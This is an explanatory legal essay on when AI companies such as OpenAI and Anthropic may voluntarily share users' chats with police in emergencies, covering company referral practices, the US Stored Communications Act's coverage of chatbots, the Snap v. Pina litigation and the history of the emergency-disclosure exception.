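# When AI Companies May Share User Chats in an Emergency: The Law of Voluntary Disclosure

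## How a private chat can reach the police

In privacy law, a voluntary disclosure happens when a company shares user data that the law allows, but does not require, it to share. AI companies face this choice because people tell chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude things they may have told nobody else, and a few write about killing someone or about suicide. The company stores these conversations, and its staff can read some of them. Privacy law generally forbids the company to share them, but most legal systems make an exception when someone's life or safety is in danger. Under this emergency exception, the company can send a chat to the police without waiting for a court order.

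AI companies now regularly make referrals, which are disclosures to police that the company itself starts. OpenAI made more than 200 between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI published no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say which countries' police it had contacted or how many cases ended in an arrest, so it is hard to tell whether 200 is a lot.

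### From a flagged message to a decision

Software first scans what users write and do. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools: classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and threatening), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When a tool flags an account or conversation, a trained employee looks at it.

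Human reviewers check flagged chats because the software can detect a violent sentence without identifying what the writer meant. A novelist and a person planning an attack can type much the same words, so the reviewer reads the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. Many flags presumably turn out to be fiction or venting and go no further. In other cases, the reviewer can find that the user broke the company's rules, or pass the case to colleagues for a longer investigation, in which they rate the overall risk against fixed criteria.

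The company may then do anything from nothing to calling the police. In the mildest response, the chatbot itself refers the user to help, without involving a reviewer or informing anyone outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that ChatGPT directs users who express suicidal intent to a crisis line, which is the 988 hotline in the United States and Samaritans in the United Kingdom.

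A ban is a more serious step, but it too stays between the company and the user, and it is routine. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for breaches of every kind and reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal. A ban protects the company's service from misuse but does little for a person the user means to hurt, since the user can still act and can open an account with a competitor.

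OpenAI has been adding measures short of a ban. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported at the end of October that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself when the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

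Each company sets its own referral threshold, the test it applies before contacting police, which can be stricter than the law's. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI says a case can qualify even if the user has not spelled out the target, means and timing. In August 2025, it was not referring self-harm cases to police, citing the privacy of ChatGPT conversations.

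*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) retells a local news report about a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude she planned to shoot up a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the chat, and an employee read it. The company judged the threat credible and informed the local police, who arrested her. The sheriff said she had admitted to using Claude like a diary.

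### Whether the company has a choice

According to that account, Anthropic acted on its own judgement in the Florida case. Much of the user data that authorities receive comes by other routes, which the law treats differently.

Compelled disclosure is the familiar route. Police obtain a warrant, a subpoena (a formal demand for evidence) or a court order. The company can object that the demand is too broad or legally defective, as Anthropic reserves the right to do in its policy on government requests, but it must comply with a valid demand whether or not it thinks anyone is in danger. American law covers the two routes in neighbouring sections of one chapter. The contents list of the United States Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018) titles section 2702 "Voluntary disclosure" and section 2703 "Required disclosure".

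Mandatory reporting also removes the company's choice, but it requires no request from police or anyone else. The main American example concerns child sexual abuse material. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* explains that a company that learns of such material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house that forwards reports to police. Companies can be fined for failing to report, but they do not have to search for the material. Van Dort finds no equivalent duty in American law for credible threats of violence. The European Union's Digital Services Act does impose one.

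The reporting duty leads to far more disclosures than voluntary referral does. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first six months of 2026, compared with about 200 police referrals in the following three months. Part of the gap must come from how often each thing happens, and part probably comes from how easy each is to recognise. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to NCMEC in the same half-year, 12,614 came from hash-matching, which detects uploaded copies of known files. A threat to kill has no known original to match, so somebody has to read it and form an opinion. This is a difficulty for any law on the subject, whether it permits disclosure or requires it.

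Voluntary disclosure happens in two ways. In a referral, the company contacts the police first, to tell them something they do not know. In an emergency request, the police already believe that a life is in danger, perhaps because someone has gone missing, and they ask the company for data without a court order because getting one would take too long. The company can still refuse. Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI (2026) requires the officer to describe the emergency, explain why there is no time for the normal legal process, and show how the data would help avert the harm.

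Referrals and emergency requests call for different judgements. In a referral, the company can read the chat but must guess at the user's life outside it. With an emergency request, it must decide whether to believe an account of events that it often cannot check, from someone who may not be a police officer. OpenAI reports that it received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It reports receiving 28 in the next six months. Anthropic received none in the second half of 2025. These figures cover only government requests, so they exclude referrals that a company starts.

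A single case can involve more than one of these routes. A company might give the police a user's name and a few messages, and the police might then return with a warrant for the entire account. Before they have the warrant, they can send a preservation request, which requires the company to keep the data but does not require it to hand the data over.

### Content and records

The law also distinguishes between content and records. Content is what the user and the chatbot wrote to each other and any files the user uploaded. Records are data about the account: the name, email address, payment details and login times. Privacy law tends to protect content more strictly, on the view that what a person says is more private than the fact that they have an account. Under OpenAI's policy, American police need a warrant for content but can get records with a subpoena.

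In an emergency, the police usually need some of the chat's content and some information identifying the user. Officers need the content to see that there is a danger, and a name and address to know where to go. An exception that covered only one of the two would be of limited use, which matters because a statute may deal with them in separate clauses.

### A ban, and then the word "may"

Statutes with emergency exceptions tend to begin with a general ban on disclosure and then list the situations in which the ban does not apply. Under the American statute, as published by FindLaw, a provider "shall not knowingly divulge" the contents of communications, but "may divulge" them in listed cases, including emergencies. Similarly, under Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), an organisation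 "may disclose personal information" without the person's consent "only if" the disclosure fits an item on a list. Court orders, police requests, tips about crime that the organisation volunteers, and emergencies are separate items on that list, each with its own conditions, so a company has to know which one it is relying on.

Because the exception says only that a company "may" disclose, a company violates this statute if it shares a chat when the exception does not apply, but not if it withholds one when the exception does. The privacy law by itself therefore gives a cautious company a reason to withhold a chat when it cannot tell whether the chat counts as an emergency. Other pressures favor disclosure, including lawsuits by victims and the prospect of being known as the company that knew of a danger and did not report it. How these pressures balance out in practice is harder to determine,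 and depends a good deal on how clearly the exception defines when a company can safely disclose.

That comes down to details on which the exceptions differ. Seven questions bring them out:

- How serious must the harm be, and to whom? A threat to kill qualifies everywhere. A threat to burn down an empty house may not. Canada's wording, "life, health or security", is wider than the "death or serious physical injury" of OpenAI's policy. It also matters whether the user's own life counts.
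- How soon must the harm be? Lawyers call this imminence. A user who sets a date six months away may be entirely serious, and yet the police would have ample time to get a warrant.
- How sure must the company be? Some laws accept good faith, an honest belief that there is an emergency. Others require reasonable grounds, so that an honest but foolish belief fails.
- Who may be told? Some exceptions allow disclosure only to public authorities. Under others a company could also warn a parent, a doctor or the intended victim.
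- How much may the company share? It could send one message, the full conversation or years of chats. In a Brazilian case that Rijo describes, in which OpenAI's information reached the authorities through the FBI, the suspect's lawyer complains that investigators received only the man's side of the conversation, without ChatGPT's replies. Sharing less protects privacy, but it can also strip out context that would help the suspect.
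- Does the user find out? The Canadian emergency item requires the company to inform the person in writing without delay. OpenAI normally tells users before it gives their data to a government, but may hold the notice back where it could put someone in danger.
- Can the user sue? A law may contain a safe harbour, a rule that protects the company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Without one, a company that turns out to have been wrong may have to defend its decision in court.

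### Three test cases

The three users below are invented. The sections on each country's law return to them so that readers can compare the answers to these questions on the same facts.

In case A, a user says whom they will attack, when, and with what weapon. This is about as much as a company could expect to learn from a chat, but the reviewer still cannot tell whether the user owns the weapon or means to carry out the attack. An exception that did not cover case A would be of little use, so the case matters mostly for the later questions on the list, about whom the company may tell and how much.

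In case B a user describes gun violence over several days but never mentions a plan, so there is no identified victim to warn and no known date to act on. A reviewer may be alarmed, but may also have read many similar chats from people who never hurt anyone. If the company reports every such user, the police will visit many harmless people, some of them young or unwell. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes OpenAI's worry that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families. The article also describes a similar real case. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user whose messages referred to gun violence, but decided against telling the police. In February 2026 it learned that the user had carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canadian ministers then summoned the company's leaders and threatened new legislation, which brought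 public attention to a little-known area of privacy law.

In case C, a user describes a plan to commit suicide, and nobody else is in danger. The danger may be as serious and immediate as in case A, but the person whose life is at risk is also the person whose privacy the company would set aside. It is also less clear that the police are the right people to call, since a relative or a crisis worker might do better and an armed officer at the door might make things worse. Yet an exception that allows disclosure only to public authorities would let the company send the chat to the police but not to the user's sister.

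## Whether the main US privacy statute covers chatbots

The American ban on disclosure and its exceptions come from the Stored Communications Act (SCA), which Congress passed in 1986. The Act binds only two kinds of service. If a chatbot is neither, the SCA does not stop its operator from showing a chat to the police, even when there is no emergency. It is not yet certain whether chatbots qualify. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026), an article for practising lawyers, found no reported decision directly addressing whether the Act protects a conversation between one person and a chatbot.

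### The two kinds of service

An "electronic communication service" is any service that gives its users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". Email is one example, and a chatbot seems to fit too, since the user sends a prompt over the internet and receives a reply. But nearly every website fits on that reading, including an airline's booking site. In 2005 a federal court in New York held, in *In re JetBlue Airways Corp. Privacy Litigation*, that JetBlue's website did not make the airline a provider of communication services, because JetBlue was a party to the communications and another company provided the internet connection. A judge could take the same view of OpenAI, because a ChatGPT user is usually not writing to another person through OpenAI's service.

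If the judge accepts that a chatbot is a communication service, the ban still protects content only while it is in "electronic storage". The California Court of Appeal stressed in *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024) that this phrase has a limited definition. It covers "temporary, intermediate storage" that is incidental to transmission, and storage "for purposes of backup protection". A prompt is in temporary storage only until it reaches the model, usually within moments. After the reply arrives, the chat stays in the user's history. It is hard to call that history a backup, since it is normally the copy that the user reopens and that the model draws on to continue the conversation. An employee who reviews a flagged chat will almost always read it at this later stage, so the temporary storage definition probably gives little protection to the chats that companies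 consider sending to the police.

The other kind of service, a "remote computing service", provides the public with "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. That describes a chatbot rather well, since the operator's computers process what the user types and store the result. (A chatbot that a firm runs only for its own staff would fail here, because the firm does not offer it to the public.)

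The ban on disclosure by a remote computing service applies only if the operator holds the communication on behalf of a customer and either received it electronically from that customer or created it by "computer processing" of what the customer sent. A chatbot generates its reply by processing the user's message, so both the message and the reply can be covered.

The harder condition, in section 2702(a)(2)(B), is that the operator must hold the communication "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" to the customer, and must not be "authorized to access" it to provide any other service. Under this wording, having that permission counts against coverage even if the operator never uses it. Most of the disagreement about chatbots concerns this sole-purpose condition.

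### What lawyers expect

On 31 March 2026 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, held a session on police demands for chats at its annual summit in Washington. IAPP's *The Legal Landscape for Law Enforcement Demands for User AI Prompts* (2026) lists four participants, from a law firm, Stanford University, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy & Technology. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, an account of the session by the law firm Perkins Coie, reports that they agreed that many chatbots are likely to be both kinds of service, and that a court could reasonably treat chats as "content" under the Act. They also acknowledged that the definitions are technical and outdated enough for a court to conclude otherwise. The discussion of the Act was brief, and the account does not mention the sole-purpose condition, so it is hard to know how much to rely on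 the word "likely".

Colorado Lawyer reaches much the same conclusion by analogy. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a federal court treated Facebook and MySpace as communication services for unopened messages and as remote computing services for opened ones. A prompt that the model has already answered looks more like an opened message, so on this analogy a chatbot would have to qualify as a remote computing service. The article's other example is weaker because it relies on a class action that Google settled to infer that the Act protects search queries, and a settlement does not decide a point of law. The article also treats companies' practice of keeping chats to improve their models as part of what makes them remote computing services, but it does not discuss the sole-purpose condition, under which that practice is probably the best argument against coverage.

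Judges have dealt with chat logs in several recent cases without having to decide whether the statute covers chatbots. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, handling copyright claims against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that it would have to keep billions of conversations, including ones that users expected to disappear, but the district judge upheld the order. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, decided the same month, a federal court in California held that the music publishers suing Anthropic had to produce only the prompts and outputs in their court filings, because the rest was protected legal work. Neither ruling depended on what an AI company may tell others about its users, since the first concerned keeping data and the second concerned the publishers' own chats.

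### A murder case about Snapchat and Facebook

The most serious challenge to coverage comes from a case that did not involve AI. Prosecutors in San Diego charged Adrian Pina with murdering his brother Samuel, who died in a shooting in December 2021. Pina's lawyers hoped that Samuel's social media accounts would show that he had a violent character or support a claim of self-defence. They already had a photograph of Samuel with the gun that killed him. In September 2023 they subpoenaed the contents of his accounts from Snap, which runs Snapchat, and Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram.

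Snap refused, and Meta did not respond. When the trial court ordered them to produce the material, both companies argued that the SCA forbade it, because the Act lets the government obtain content with a warrant but gives a criminal defendant no way to do so. The judge asked whether they would have opposed the same request from the police. Lawyers for both said they would have complied with a valid search warrant, and the judge ordered them to produce the material.

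In July 2024 the Court of Appeal held that the Act did not apply, though it told the companies to send the material to the trial judge, who would decide in private what Pina's lawyers could see. The court took its theory from a 2020 concurring opinion by the state's then chief justice, Tani Cantil-Sakauye, who had urged courts to examine whether Facebook's business model puts it outside the Act. Users of both platforms had agreed that the companies could use their content for the companies' own purposes. Meta uses it to target advertising, and Snap's terms allow it to review content "at any time and for any reason".

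The court concluded that the ban on disclosure by remote computing services did not cover Snap and Meta, because both conceded that they did not hold messages solely for storage and processing and that their terms authorised them to do more. Snap argued that "solely" matters only if the user has given the company no wider permission. The court thought this made little sense, since users who give such permission do not have the expectation of privacy that Congress set out to protect.

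The court's treatment of communication services is less convincing. It accepted that the companies stored messages partly for transmission and backup, but held that their additional, "profit-driven" purposes took the messages outside the Act. Yet "solely" appears in the clause on remote computing services, not in the definition of electronic storage. On the plain words, a message that a company keeps for both backup and advertising is still kept for backup. The court found the text slightly clearer on remote computing, which hurts the case that the SCA covers chatbots because that case depends mostly on the remote computing definition.

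Snap and Meta argue that the ruling is an outlier. In a filing summarised in MLex's *Snap, Meta say defense lawyers, professors misinterpret Stored Communications Act* (2025), they told the California Supreme Court that every court to address the question had found that the Act bars disclosure in response to subpoenas unless an exception applies. The Court of Appeal had already addressed this point, explaining that the earlier courts held or assumed that the Act covered social media without considering the business-model argument. That seems a fair answer to the claim that the ruling is an outlier. It is a weaker answer to the concern that few private messages would keep the Act's protection under the ruling, because a great many online services reserve some right to use what their customers write.

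EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Mozilla Corporation, argues that people reasonably expect a company not to pass on their messages even when it has access to them. Most users probably do expect this, but it is less clear that Congress wrote that expectation into section 2702(a)(2)(B). ACLU of Northern California (2025) and the national ACLU also filed in support of the companies. The optimism about coverage at the IAPP session therefore came partly from organisations with a stake in a broad reading of the statute, and it reached the public through Perkins Coie, the law firm representing Meta, which needs a broad reading in the case.

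Snap also objected that companies would find it harder to identify wrongdoing and report it to the police, because looking for it would make their users lose the Act's protection. The court answered that companies outside the Act "can voluntarily disclose wrongdoing to authorities". Giving up coverage does let a company report more freely, but a company that wants to stay covered still has a reason not to look for wrongdoing.

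The California Supreme Court agreed to review the case in September 2024, and until it rules, the appeal decision does not bind other California courts. *The court's docket still has some old undecided cases* (2026), an At the Lectern post by a law firm that filed a brief in the case, listed it as undecided on 8 September 2026. The court had not yet sent the letter that precedes oral argument.

The court's eventual decision may not help AI companies much. NACDL's *Snap v. Pina*, a page from the American association of criminal defence lawyers, presents a brief asking the court to hold simply that the Act creates no unqualified privilege against producing evidence. A ruling on that ground could settle the dispute over Pina's subpoena without deciding whether a company breaks the law when it volunteers a chat. A similar dispute in Oregon produced even less guidance. In *Oregon v. Ayon Urbano*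 (2026), the Oregon Supreme Court declined "on this record at this time" to overturn an order quashing a defendant's subpoena to Meta. According to Meta's *Answering Brief on the Merits* (2026), the defendant had not even argued that the Act's own terms allowed disclosure.

### Companies that train on chats

An AI company that trains its next model on users' chats keeps those chats partly to improve its own product. On the Court of Appeal's reading, the company would fail the sole-purpose condition much as Snap did, because Snap's terms also let it analyse content to improve its services and develop new ones.

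The company has a stronger argument than Snap had. A chatbot is a computer processing service, so improving it is arguably part of providing it, unlike selling advertisements. This argument helps somewhat with the second half of the condition, which concerns access for services "other than storage or computer processing". It helps less with the first half, which requires that the company hold the chat solely to serve the customer who wrote it, because training on one person's chats mostly benefits other people and the company.

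If the Act's coverage depends on whether a company trains on a user's chats, it could cover some users and not others. People who have opted out of training and businesses whose contracts forbid it might keep the Act's protection, while users on the default settings lose it.

Opting out of training does not end safety review, however. A company that scans chats for threats and lets employees read the flagged ones is also accessing content, and the permissions that Snap cited from its own terms included looking for material that breaks its rules. Under a strict reading of the condition, the monitoring that brings the user in case A to a reviewer's attention would also take the chat out of the Act. A court could avoid this odd result by treating safety checks as part of running the service, like a spam filter on email. The appeal decision leaves some room for that reading, because it focused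 mainly on companies that use content for profit.

### The company as a party to the chat

Another argument for disclosure is that a prompt may be a message to OpenAI, which would make OpenAI its recipient. The recipient of a letter can generally show it to anyone. Section 2702(b)(1) allows a provider to disclose a communication to "an addressee or intended recipient", which shows that Congress thought recipients were entitled to the message.

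That exception alone does not allow a company to give the chat to the police, since it only lets a provider deliver a message to the person it was meant for. But section 2702(b)(3) allows disclosure with the consent of the originator or of "an addressee or intended recipient". A company that counted as the recipient of its users' prompts could consent to its own disclosure of them. It could also claim to be the originator of the chatbot's replies and consent to the disclosure of those.

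The argument that an AI company is the intended recipient of its users' chats would let the company send any chat to anyone, which would leave nothing of the ban on disclosure. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the definition of a remote computing service, whose customers always send their data to the company for processing. If receiving data for that purpose made a company the intended recipient, every such service could exempt itself.

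What users intend may also matter. Most presumably want a program to process their words and do not want an employee to read them. The Florida woman who, according to the sheriff, used Claude like a diary was surely not writing to Anthropic's staff. But someone who asks a chatbot for advice wants an answer, and the company's own system provides it, which makes the company look more like a correspondent than a firm that merely stores files. A judge who found this persuasive could follow the JetBlue decision and hold that the company is not a communication service, without relying on the recipient exception. The judge would still have to decide whether the company meets the definition of a remote computing service.

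### What applies outside the Act

A company that the SCA doesn't cover could report the user in case B without first deciding whether days of violent messages amount to an emergency. In case C, it could call the user's sister. Users could not sue it under the SCA for disclosing too much.

The Act separately bars covered providers from giving a customer's account records to a governmental entity, and that ban contains neither the storage requirement nor the sole-purpose condition. If a court held only that a chat fails those tests, the company might still be a provider for account records. It could then send the police the threatening messages but would need an exception to add the user's name. The Court of Appeal did not resolve this, because in some passages it treated Snap and Meta as falling outside the two definitions, and in others it said only that the Act did not protect the content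 at issue.

If the Act does not cover a company, contract would be the main limit on what it may disclose. The Court of Appeal emphasised that Snap and Meta would not be free to publicise what users had given them, because their agreements with users would still govern. But companies draft those agreements and can reserve a right to contact the police. Such a clause could help even a company that the Act does cover, because a 1986 congressional report that the court quoted suggests that users may implicitly consent to a disclosure by continuing to use a service whose published rules provide for it. It is uncertain how far a judge would apply that to police referrals under terms that few people read.

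A company also has to keep to what it tells the public. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws, so a company that promises confidentiality, even outside the contract, and then shares chats freely risks an enforcement action. For example, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to police. If it had then quietly begun to refer people like the user in case C, a regulator could have asked whether it had misled them.

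State privacy law would restrict some disclosures and permit others. California's consumer privacy statute lets businesses cooperate with police over conduct that they reasonably and in good faith believe may be illegal. This would fit the threat to kill in case A, but it fits case C poorly because suicide is not a crime. The statute also provides for emergency requests from government agencies, but that doesn't help a company that contacts the agency first.

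Cantil-Sakauye expected the market to provide much of the protection against disclosure, reasoning that a company known for volunteering its users' communications would not survive for long. That is plausible for a company that hands chats to anyone who asks. Market pressure is a weaker check on occasional referrals to the police, which the user may never hear about and many other customers may approve of.

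AI companies would lose some legal protection if the Act did not cover them. Police would still generally need a warrant to compel the disclosure of private messages, under California law and federal case law. Private litigants would gain more. Colorado Lawyer explains that courts have read the SCA to bar civil subpoenas to covered providers for the content of messages. Without that protection, a spouse in a divorce could try to get chats directly from OpenAI. A company that wants the protection has to maintain that the Act covers it, so it would struggle to argue, after a referral goes wrong, that the Act never applied. It is therefore safer for companies to follow the emergency exception as if the Act did apply. The uncertainty would then matter mainly for chats like those in case B, where it is unclear whether there is an emergency at all.

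## What the US emergency exception says

A company that treats the Stored Communications Act as binding has to fit a referral under section 2702(b)(8) for content and section 2702(c)(4) for records. In the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, the two clauses currently have the same wording except that the first allows disclosure of "communications relating to the emergency" and the second of "information relating to the emergency". Under both, a company may disclose to a "governmental entity" if it believes "in good faith" that there is an emergency, that "any person" is in "danger of death or serious physical injury", and that the disclosure has to happen "without delay".

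Neither clause contains the word "imminent". Congress once required something close to it, and then took the requirement out.

### From "immediate danger" to "danger"

The 1986 Act had no emergency exception. Orin Kerr, a law professor who had worked at the Justice Department, described the result in *Implementation of the USA PATRIOT Act* (2005), the record of a House Judiciary Committee hearing. When an internet provider offered records in an emergency, the FBI had to refuse them. A prosecutor then had to find a judge, get an order for the records and serve it on the provider, which took between a few hours and a day. Kerr thought Congress had forgotten to write an exception.

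Section 212 of the USA PATRIOT Act added an emergency exception for both content and records in October 2001. Congress loosened the content clause in 2002 and the records clause in 2006. The amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010) preserve the older wording.

| Clause | Belief | Danger | Need for disclosure | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
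| Content, 2001 | "reasonably believes" | "immediate danger" | "requires disclosure of the information without delay" | Law enforcement agency |
| Content, since 2002 | "in good faith, believes" | "danger" | "requires disclosure without delay of communications relating to the emergency" | Governmental entity |
| Records, 2001 | "reasonably believes" | "immediate danger" | "justifies disclosure of the information" | Governmental entity |
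| Records, since 2006 | "in good faith, believes" | "danger" | "requires disclosure without delay of information relating to the emergency" | Governmental entity |

For more than three years, then, a company could disclose a threatening email more easily than the sender's name. Even the Justice Department seems to have missed this difference. In *The Emergency Disclosure Provision of the USA PATRIOT Act*, Moschella (2005) told Congress on the department's behalf that the exception required an "immediate risk" for both content and records, although Congress had dropped that requirement for content in 2002.

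Congress kept the stricter wording elsewhere. The U.S. Code's *Emergency pen register and trap and trace device installation* lets officials begin recording whom a person calls or emails without first getting a court order, but only if an official "reasonably determines" that there is "immediate danger" or another listed emergency. A judge comparing the two laws would have good reason to treat the omission of the stricter wording from section 2702 as deliberate.

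### Who may receive the chat

The 2001 content clause allowed disclosure only to law enforcement. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Report 107-497* (2002), which explains the 2002 change, a company that learned of something like a biological attack might do better to call the Centers for Disease Control. Yeh and Doyle's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005 (H.R. 3199)* (2006) explains that the 2006 law defined "governmental entity" as a department or agency of the United States, a state, or a political subdivision of a state. The definition includes city police and county health departments but not foreign police, a problem that a later section discusses.

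The committee also expected companies to be able to call a hospital. The statute's text is narrower than the committee's description, because a private hospital is not an agency of local government, though a county hospital may well be.

A user's family and the intended victim are not governmental entities. The Act bans disclosing content "to anyone", according to a Department of Justice (2014) legal analysis, and the emergency exception lifts that ban only for government recipients. If a company phones the target in case A and describes the threat, it breaks the Act unless another exception applies, even if the call saves the target's life. The emergency exception doesn't cover private schools either. A public school district could argue that it is a local government agency, but a company would be safer calling the police. The Act does not stop the police from then warning the school or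 the victim. The committee's explanation mentions public agencies and hospitals but not relatives or victims, so leaving them out of the exception may have been an oversight.

The rule for records is nearly the opposite, because the ban on disclosing them covers only governmental entities. Section 2702(c)(6) expressly permits disclosure to anyone else. Even without an emergency, the company could tell the sister in case C that her brother has an account and logged in an hour ago. It could not tell her why it was calling, because federal law defines the contents of a communication to include any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning", which covers a paraphrase. A bare request to check on him might be lawful, though the sister would surely guess the reason.

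### What the company must believe

Providers had complained to the House Judiciary Committee that "reasonably believes" was too hard a test and might deter them from reporting an emergency. Susan Koeppen, a lawyer at Microsoft, testified that the new wording would let them decide "promptly and without hesitation". Microsoft had an obvious interest in an easier test, and the committee's explanation gives no example of a provider that had held back. Three years later, Moschella described a website operator who, fearing a lawsuit, at first refused to identify someone who had posted a threat to kill a teacher and several students. The operator agreed after a prosecutor explained that the exception existed. This supports telling companies about the law, but it is only weak evidence that the word "reasonably" was the obstacle.

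At the hearing recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Cyber Security Enhancement Act of 2001* (2002), Robert Scott, the senior Democrat on the crime subcommittee, was "not convinced that the case has been made" for loosening the standard again so soon. By May, Scott supported the change. He argued that an employee on duty should not have to wake the company's lawyer when the FBI reports a threat to life, and that if there was time to consult the lawyer, there was time for the FBI to get a warrant. This argument works well for an emergency request but badly for a referral, where the police cannot seek a warrant because they do not yet know that anything is wrong.

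*The Cyber Security Enhancement Act's Good Faith Disclosure Exception*, a FindLaw commentary, objected to the bill, noting that the 2001 test had depended on what public safety, "objectively viewed", urgently required. It predicted more frequent disclosures, with no court oversight and no notice to the customer.

Under the present wording, a company is not in breach if it shares a chat because a reviewer honestly mistook a novelist's draft for a real plan. The text does not settle how unreasonable a belief can be before a judge doubts that it was honest, which is the main subject of the next section. It also does not settle whose belief counts when a reviewer is alarmed and a manager is not. A company that let software send chats to the police, with no employee reading them first, would have trouble showing that anyone believed there was an emergency. The good-faith wording also applies only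 to the emergency. A company that honestly mistakes the recipient for a police officer has to rely on another part of the Act for protection.

**Danger.** The exception sets no minimum probability. Danger means risk, so the company has to believe only that someone is at risk of death or serious physical injury, not that the user will attack. The Act does not define "serious physical injury". Damage to property alone is not enough, although many threats to property also endanger people. Willie Hulon of the FBI told the 2005 hearing about an email threatening to burn down a mosque in El Paso unless hostages in Iraq were released. The FBI used the exception to find the sender.

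**"Any person"** includes the user, so the exception covers suicide. It also includes strangers and people the company cannot identify. The danger need not come from a future crime. In one of Hulon's cases, the killer had already murdered a pregnant woman and cut the unborn baby from her body. Information from internet companies led the FBI to the killer, and the baby was recovered within a day.

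Some of Hulon's other examples are harder to reconcile with the text. In one, the FBI obtained account information about a group it suspected of attacking American forces in Iraq, because the group might be planning more attacks. At the time, the records clause still required "immediate danger". "Might be planning" sounds like an ordinary investigation, though the companies may have known more than Hulon could say in public.

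**Without delay.** The House Judiciary Committee gave two examples to explain why the word "immediate" should be removed from the exception. In the first, someone plans to bomb an elementary school next week. The provider should not have to guess whether a week away counts as immediate, and the police may need the whole week to find the bomber. In the second, someone emails a friend about a terrorist attack they are planning but gives no date. The committee thought the danger was clear even though its timing was unknown.

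The committee also argued that the word was unnecessary, since an emergency by its dictionary definition "demands immediate action" and the clause already required disclosure without delay. This is hard to reconcile with the examples, because removing a redundant word should change nothing. The two arguments are consistent if the disclosure, rather than the harm, is what must be urgent, since a bombing planned for next week can require a phone call today.

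On that reading, a referral about an attack six months away is possible but harder to defend. The company can argue that the police could not get a warrant unless it told them what the user wrote. But it would also have to believe that the disclosure could not wait, and it would struggle to show that belief if it had left the chat in a review queue for three weeks.

### How much the company may send

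Congress added the phrase "relating to the emergency" to the content clause in 2002. The committee read it to mean that the provider "could only disclose communications that relate to the emergency", which excludes years of chats about homework and recipes.

The limit is loose, however, because a message can relate to an emergency without being needed to deal with it. A question the user asked last month about rifles probably qualifies, and a long complaint about a divorce might if the former spouse is the target. The chatbot's replies in the same conversation seem to qualify too, but the clause doesn't require a company to include them. Of the records, a name, an address and recent login details are easy to justify sharing, but a full payment history usually isn't.

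### Other exceptions a company might use

Consent is the most flexible alternative because it requires no emergency and allows disclosure to anyone. Under section 2702(b)(3), a company may disclose content with the "lawful consent" of the person who wrote it, or of the subscriber if the company is a remote computing service. Section 2702(c)(2) does the same for records. A company could rely on terms of service that let it report threats, if a judge accepted them as consent. Even valid terms permit only the disclosures they describe, so a clause about "law enforcement" would not allow the company to call the user's sister. On a workplace account, the subscriber is probably the employer, who might be able to consent to the disclosure of an employee's chats.

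A user's specific consent is much safer than a general clause. If a user names a relative for the company to contact in a crisis and agrees to let it share messages, the company can tell that relative things the emergency exception would not let it disclose.

Section 2702(b)(5) permits disclosure that is "necessarily incident" to providing the service or to protecting the provider's "rights or property", and section 2702(c)(3) applies the same rule to records. A company could rely on this rule when a user attacks its systems, but a user who threatens a neighbour does not endanger the company's property. If the rule also covered reporting the threat to protect the company from a lawsuit by the neighbour, it would apply to almost any alarming chat and make the emergency exception largely redundant.

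The third alternative, section 2702(b)(7), dates from 1986. It lets a company give a law enforcement agency content that the company "inadvertently obtained" and that appears to concern the commission of a crime, even if there is no danger or urgency. Kerr pointed out at the 2005 hearing that a provider could use this exception to disclose a threat it came across by accident. Moschella's statement to Congress that no exception before 2001 covered a disclosure to save lives was therefore too broad.

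AI companies will find this exception hard to use because they run software to detect threats. A reviewer who opens a chat because a classifier flagged it for violence probably has not obtained it inadvertently, unlike an engineer who comes across a murder plan while fixing a fault. The exception also requires an apparent crime, and fantasies about violence are often not crimes. The exceptions for records include no equivalent, so a company relying on (b)(7) alone could give the police the user's messages but not the user's name. The police would need a subpoena or other legal process to learn the name.

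### Lawsuits and defences

A user can sue under section 2707 if a company knowingly or intentionally violates the Act. The court can award the user's actual losses and any profit the company made from the violation, with a minimum of $1,000, as well as legal costs. It can also award punitive damages if the violation was wilful or intentional. The sums are modest for a large company. If all of OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals between July and September 2026 had been unlawful, the minimum damages would have been about $200,000. Legal fees and bad publicity would probably cost the company more.

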